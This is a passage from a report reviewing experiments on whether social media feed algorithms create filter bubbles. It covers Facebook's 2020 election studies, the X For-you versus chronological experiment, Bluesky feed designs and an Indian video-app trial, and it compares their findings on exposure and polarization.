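| Bilibili | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Kuaishou | 0.27 | 0.24 |

Bilibili's feed changed most for both agents, and Douyin's barely changed for agent B. But Zhao and colleagues don't report a comparison run in which an agent kept its original habits for all 800 videos. Two batches of 400 videos would differ somewhat by chance, and more if the platform rotates subjects from day to day, as TikTok seems to. Some of each score may reflect ordinary turnover in the feed rather than a response to the user. The agents were based on only two people, so adding a third could also change the ranking of the platforms.

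## What feed experiments show about the filter-bubble hypothesis

Test accounts can reveal a narrow feed, but not whether it changes anyone's opinions. To learn how feeds affect people, researchers have to alter the feeds of real users, which they have done on Facebook, Instagram, X, Bluesky and an Indian video app. Their results differ partly because each experiment replaced the usual feed with a different alternative.

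### Three links that can fail separately

The filter-bubble hypothesis needs three things to be true:

1. The algorithm shows people a narrower range of material than a stated alternative would, such as a chronological feed.
2. This narrowing goes beyond what people's own choices of friends, follows and clicks would produce.
3. The narrower feed changes what people believe or do.

An algorithm could hide opposing views from someone who would have scrolled past them anyway, or severely narrow a user's feed without changing their opinions.

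A high out-of-network share rules out only the simplest kind of narrowing, in which people see nothing but their friends' posts.

When nearly every post came from friends and followed pages, a platform could blame a one-sided feed on the user's friends. A platform that fills half the feed with strangers' posts is more responsible for the mix, although its picks still reflect what the user has clicked on. A higher share of posts from outside the network therefore increases the algorithm's potential effect, which can make the feed either more varied or more uniform.

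The share is no guide to beliefs, since people may ignore strangers' posts or trust them less than a friend's.

### Friends, ranking and clicks on Facebook in 2014

Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015), who worked at Facebook, examined both narrowing and choice in *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook*. They studied 10.1 million American users who stated a political leaning in their profiles. Over six months from July 2014, they tracked which news stories these users' friends shared, which appeared in the users' feeds, and which the users clicked on.

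| Stage | Liberals | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-cutting share of news if people saw a random selection | 45% | 40% |
| Cross-cutting share of news that friends shared | 24% | 35% |
| Relative reduction from ranking | 8% | 5% |
| Further relative reduction from clicks | 6% | 17% |

The reductions are relative, so ranking took liberals from 24% to about 22%. Their choice of friends had a much larger effect.

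The researchers concluded that people's own choices limited their exposure to opposing views more than ranking did. If "choices" means clicks, this is true of conservatives but not of liberals, for whom ranking had a slightly larger effect. The study covered only people who state their politics on Facebook, a small minority who may be unusually partisan. Every story in it had been shared by a friend, so the results can't show how recommended posts from strangers would have changed what people saw.

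### The 2020 election studies

Meta and a group of outside academics studied Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election and published four papers in July 2023.

*Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison of stages for 208 million American users. Liberal and conservative audiences were more separate in the political news they saw than in the news available to them, and more separate still in the news they engaged with. A substantial set of news sources had almost exclusively conservative audiences. The greater separation in what users saw supports the claim that ranking narrowed exposure, though the ranking system may have been following users' habits. *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, the Niskanen Center's interview with one of the project's researchers, describes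 some conservative users as in a bubble but questions whether the algorithm is to blame for polarization.

The other three papers reported experiments. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) used Facebook's estimates of people's politics to classify friends, Pages and groups as like-minded, cross-cutting or neither. In the summer of 2020, the median American user got 50.4% of their feed from like-minded sources and 14.7% from cross-cutting ones. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Political posts made up only 6.9% of what the median user saw, so most posts from like-minded sources weren't about politics.

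For three months from 24 September, the researchers moved posts from like-minded sources lower in the feeds of some of their 23,377 volunteers. These sources supplied 36.2% of what the treated group saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. Most of the 17.5-point difference went to sources that were neither like-minded nor cross-cutting, so cross-cutting sources gained less than 9 percentage points.

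The change had no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including ideological extremity and affective polarization (dislike of the other party's supporters). Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) reports an experiment that gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the algorithmic one. These users spent much less time on the apps and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more from moderate friends and sources with politically mixed audiences. Facebook's algorithm had therefore been showing people less from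 these friends and sources than a chronological feed would. But switching feeds had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes.

The last experiment removed reshared posts from some Facebook users' feeds. It was the project's closest test of strangers' influence, because reshares were then a main way strangers' posts reached people. In a second 2023 paper, *Reshares on social media amplify political news*, Guess and colleagues report that these users saw much less political news and knew less about current events, but their political attitudes didn't measurably change.

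Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, took the four papers as evidence that there is a limit to how much changing feed algorithms can reduce polarization.

### What critics say about the 2020 studies

Wagner (2023), whom the project had engaged as an outside observer, criticized its arrangement as "independence by permission" because the academics depended on Meta for access. According to Nyhan and colleagues' paper, the lead academics had the final say over the analysis and the text, took no payment, and registered their plans before the data were available, and Meta couldn't block publication. These rules limit Meta's influence over the findings, but they don't let outsiders choose which data Meta collects or repeat the experiment without its help.

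In another criticism, a 2024 letter to *Science*, Bagchi and colleagues argued that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so its algorithm showed users less misinformation than usual. Random assignment still makes the comparison valid for that autumn, because both groups used Facebook in the same weeks, but the results may not apply to the algorithm Meta ran before or after.

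Nyhan and colleagues demoted like-minded content as strongly as they could without leaving some people's feeds almost empty. For ethical reasons, they didn't test increasing it. Their experiment therefore tested whether loosening a filter bubble for three months undoes its effects, and it can't show whether years inside one create those effects.

Experiments on individuals also miss effects that spread between people. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) points out that the choices of people who get recommendations also influence the control group. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) adds that users learn from ranking which posts will spread, and that this gradually changes the posts available to everyone. People with a chronological feed therefore still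 read posts written to suit the algorithm.

These studies describe a feed made mostly of posts from users' own connections, which is their most important limitation for this report. Nyhan and colleagues wrote in 2023 that social media feeds typically contained only posts from accounts that users already followed. That was roughly true of Facebook in 2020, but it no longer is.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

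In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied a feed that recommends many posts from accounts users don't follow. They ran their experiment in the summer of 2023 without X's cooperation, using the choice X offered between its algorithmic "For you" feed and its chronological "Following" feed.

The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month. Before the experiment, 76% of them used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people. Of the participants, 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

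This design contains two experiments. One turned the algorithm on for some of the 1,206 people who started on the chronological feed. The other turned it off for some of the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed. The rest kept their original feed. The table compares the people whose feed changed with those who started on the same feed and kept it. Differences are in percentage points, and asterisks mark those that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

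| Outcome | Algorithm turned on | Algorithm turned off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7* | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5* | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4* | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7* | +0.2 |
| Follows a political activist | +2.3 | −0.7 |

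Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions on policy and current events into one index. Turning the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in the conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Turning it off moved the index by 0.02, which could easily be chance. The reported statistics imply an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for that change, so a reversal as large as the original effect is unlikely.

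In the X experiment, neither change affected which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side, matching the results of the Facebook studies. The new effects were on opinions about current issues, which may shift more easily than party loyalty.

Changing a feed can affect hostility between parties within a week. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi et al., 2024) reports an experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down X users' feeds. The effect on affective polarization was equivalent to about three years of change in the population. The experiment selected posts for hostility, regardless of who wrote them, so a post's content may matter more for this effect than whether it comes from a stranger.

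#### What the algorithm showed people

Some participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

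Gauthier and colleagues confirmed that the algorithmic feed added posts from accounts users didn't follow and reordered posts from accounts they did. The article compares the two feeds as wholes, so it doesn't show the separate effects of the added posts and the reordering.

Suppose half the algorithmic feed came from accounts users didn't follow, in line with Twitter's 2023 figure, and the other half had the same mix as the chronological feed. News organizations would then supply at least 13.4% of posts, even if none of the accounts users didn't follow were news organizations. They actually supplied 11.3%. Unless out-of-network posts made up more than about 58% of the feed, X must also have been demoting news organizations that users followed.

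### How strangers become part of the network

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm still affects what people see after they leave the algorithmic feed, because they keep following accounts it showed them. Suppose 50 of the 100 posts in a user's feed come from accounts the user doesn't follow, including five from one conservative activist. If the user follows the activist and sees the same 100 posts, the out-of-network share falls from 50% to 45%. If the user then switches to the chronological feed, the other 45 out-of-network posts disappear, but the activist's posts can remain.

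Recommendations can change a user's later in-network posts by leading them to follow new accounts. A chronological feed is therefore also less neutral than it appears, since past recommendations helped determine which accounts are in it. Comparing chronological and algorithmic feeds at one moment misses this part of the algorithm's influence.

The participants' chronological feeds support this account. After seven weeks, the share of posts from conservative accounts in these feeds was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched the algorithm on than for those who hadn't. That is a 60% increase, but the confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points, and only 599 people in the whole experiment ran the extension at the end.

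Follows may not explain the whole asymmetry. Let $D$ be the effect on opinions of seeing recommended posts, which ends when the posts disappear, and let $F$ be the effect of accounts that people followed because of those posts. Then

$$\text{effect of turning on} = D + F, \qquad \text{effect of turning off} = -D$$

The experiment put $D + F$ at 0.12 and $-D$ at 0.02, so $D$ is close to zero and $F$ must account for nearly all of the effect. But only 556 people who started on the chronological feed shared their account names, and in a group half that size, a difference of 3.7 percentage points is about ten people. People who already followed conservative accounts may have added more of them, but the follows would still need to have a strong effect.

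The simple model also assumes that opinions fade as soon as posts disappear. But a user persuaded by a recommended post in July may still hold that opinion in September, so the algorithm could have a lasting effect even if the user's network stayed the same.

People who choose a chronological feed may also react differently from those who keep the default. The asymmetry remained after Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, but they couldn't rule out differences in personality. Many people with a chronological feed had probably seen the algorithmic one before, since they had to opt out of it. The experiment therefore measures the effect of returning to the algorithmic feed for some people and of seeing it for the first time for others.

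### Three feeds on Bluesky

Gauthier and colleagues compared two feeds that X itself offered. Bluesky lets outsiders build their own, and Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, used this to compare three. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of them for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

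- a chronological feed
- an engagement-based feed, which favoured posts the user was likely to react to
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which also predicted engagement but pushed down toxic political posts and people who posted more than five times in a day, and pushed up constructive political posts

Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports that the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives the post-election increase in political posts as 57.3%, so the figure of nearly 80% may apply mainly to outrage.

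People with the engagement-based feed came to believe that their own side disliked the other more than it really did. But their posting, liking and sharing didn't differ significantly. Requiring participants to log in twice a day and interact with something at least three times a week may have hidden some differences in behaviour.

After the election, people with the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement-based feed. The scoring formula that Brady and colleagues published for the diversified feed penalizes toxicity, so some of the fall in toxic posts was a direct result of the formula, although Kellogg Insight describes the algorithm as reducing divisive content without moderating it.

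The diversified feed was planned to draw half its posts from a user's network and half from outside it. The system took candidates for recommendation from the most popular posts on the whole platform and matched them to each user's past likes. The experiment wasn't designed to isolate the effect of strangers' posts, because the feeds also differed in how they ranked posts. It shows that ranking can change how hostile a feed seems, but a feed can contain more outrage without being less varied. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may not apply to a more politically mixed platform.

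### Random posts on an Indian video app

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2024) reports a trial in India that replaced personalized feeds with unpersonalized ones on a TikTok-like app with nearly 200 million users. Followed accounts matter little on the app, so both the normal feed and its replacement consisted mostly of strangers' posts.

From February 2023 until the end of the year, the app stopped personalizing the feeds of about a million users by replacing each user's learned preferences with random numbers close to the average user's. About four million others kept their personalized feeds. Kalra analysed 231,814 active Hindi-language users and focused on "toxic" posts, mainly ones attacking India's Muslim minority.

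During the first month, users with random posts:

- saw 27% fewer toxic posts
- shared 20% fewer toxic posts
- spent 35% less time on the app
- shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they did see, with the rate up 18%

Some of the fall in exposure to toxic posts came from people using the app less. Users with personalized feeds viewed an average of 247 posts in the month, while those with random posts viewed 35 fewer (14%). Based on these averages, the share of viewed posts that were toxic fell by only about 15%.

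The reductions were largest among people who had seen the most toxic posts before the trial. Personalization had given them more hateful material than an average feed would contain, even though nearly all the posts in their feeds came from strangers. This is direct evidence that an algorithm can narrow a feed even when almost all of it comes from outside the user's network.

The higher sharing rate is evidence that users' choices matter. Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%, because people seek out what they like. In a survey of about 8,000 users, those shown random posts had much the same political attitudes as those with personalized feeds. However, few of the people Kalra contacted responded, and those who did may differ from the rest.

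### Three readings of the evidence

The experiments leave room for three views of what has happened to the filter bubble as feeds have filled with strangers.

The most optimistic interpretation is that the bubble has weakened because feeds now reach beyond friends. On X, conservative posts made up 9.3% of the political content in Democrats' algorithmic feeds, compared with 5.4% in their chronological feeds, which come from accounts they follow. On Facebook in 2020, only 14.7% of the median user's feed came from cross-cutting sources, which left plenty of room for improvement. But 9.3% is still low, and the Indian trial shows that a feed of posts from strangers can be narrower than an average feed.

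A second view is that filter bubbles now form around users' inferred interests rather than their friends. The best evidence comes from the Indian trial and from TikTok test accounts whose feeds filled with betting or cooking after they watched a few videos. On X, too, the algorithm promoted activists from a user's own side more strongly than those from the other. An interest-based bubble could be harder to notice than one made of friends, because the user never chose its members. The evidence that it changes beliefs is much weaker. Kalra found no difference in attitudes, and people in the trial went looking for the posts they missed, so their tastes would have narrowed their viewing to some extent anyway. TikTok users' main topics also change from day to day, which doesn't fit the idea of a sealed bubble.

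The third view is that algorithms tilt everyone's feed the same way instead of sealing people into separate bubbles. To test this, researchers can compare each group's algorithmic feed with its chronological one. Separate bubbles would move the two sides' feeds apart, and a common slant would move both in one direction. Gauthier and colleagues report the conservative share of political content for each group:

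| Group | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 5.4% | 9.3% | +3.9 points |
| Republicans and Independents | 52.4% | 54.2% | +1.8 points |
| Gap between the groups | 47.0 points | 44.9 points | −2.1 points |

Both groups' feeds moved to the right, and the gap between them shrank slightly. An earlier study, *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021), found a similar tilt to the right. It compared Twitter's algorithmic feed with the chronological feeds of a control group of nearly two million accounts. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. But those figures compare parties' total reach, so they don't show whether left-wing users saw more posts from the right.

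A platform can slant users' feeds in the same political direction without favouring a party. In Science Media Centre Spain's collection of expert reactions, *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that X promotes whatever engages people, which in the United States in 2023 happened to be conservative content. The same system could slant feeds the other way in another country.

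Gauthier and colleagues found that the slant mainly changed the opinions of Republicans and Independents. Democrats' views barely moved, although their feeds had shifted more. Bonk (2026) reports a different imbalance in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*. X's feed also promoted activists from each user's own side, which suggests that it was partly personalized and partly slanted for everyone.

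For political content on X in 2023, a slant shared across users fits the evidence better than separate bubbles. On short-video apps, where people follow few accounts and the system learns mainly from what they watch, inferred interests better explain what people see. Neither result can be assumed to hold for Facebook or Instagram today, and the election experiments on those apps took place in 2020, before strangers' posts filled so much of the feed.
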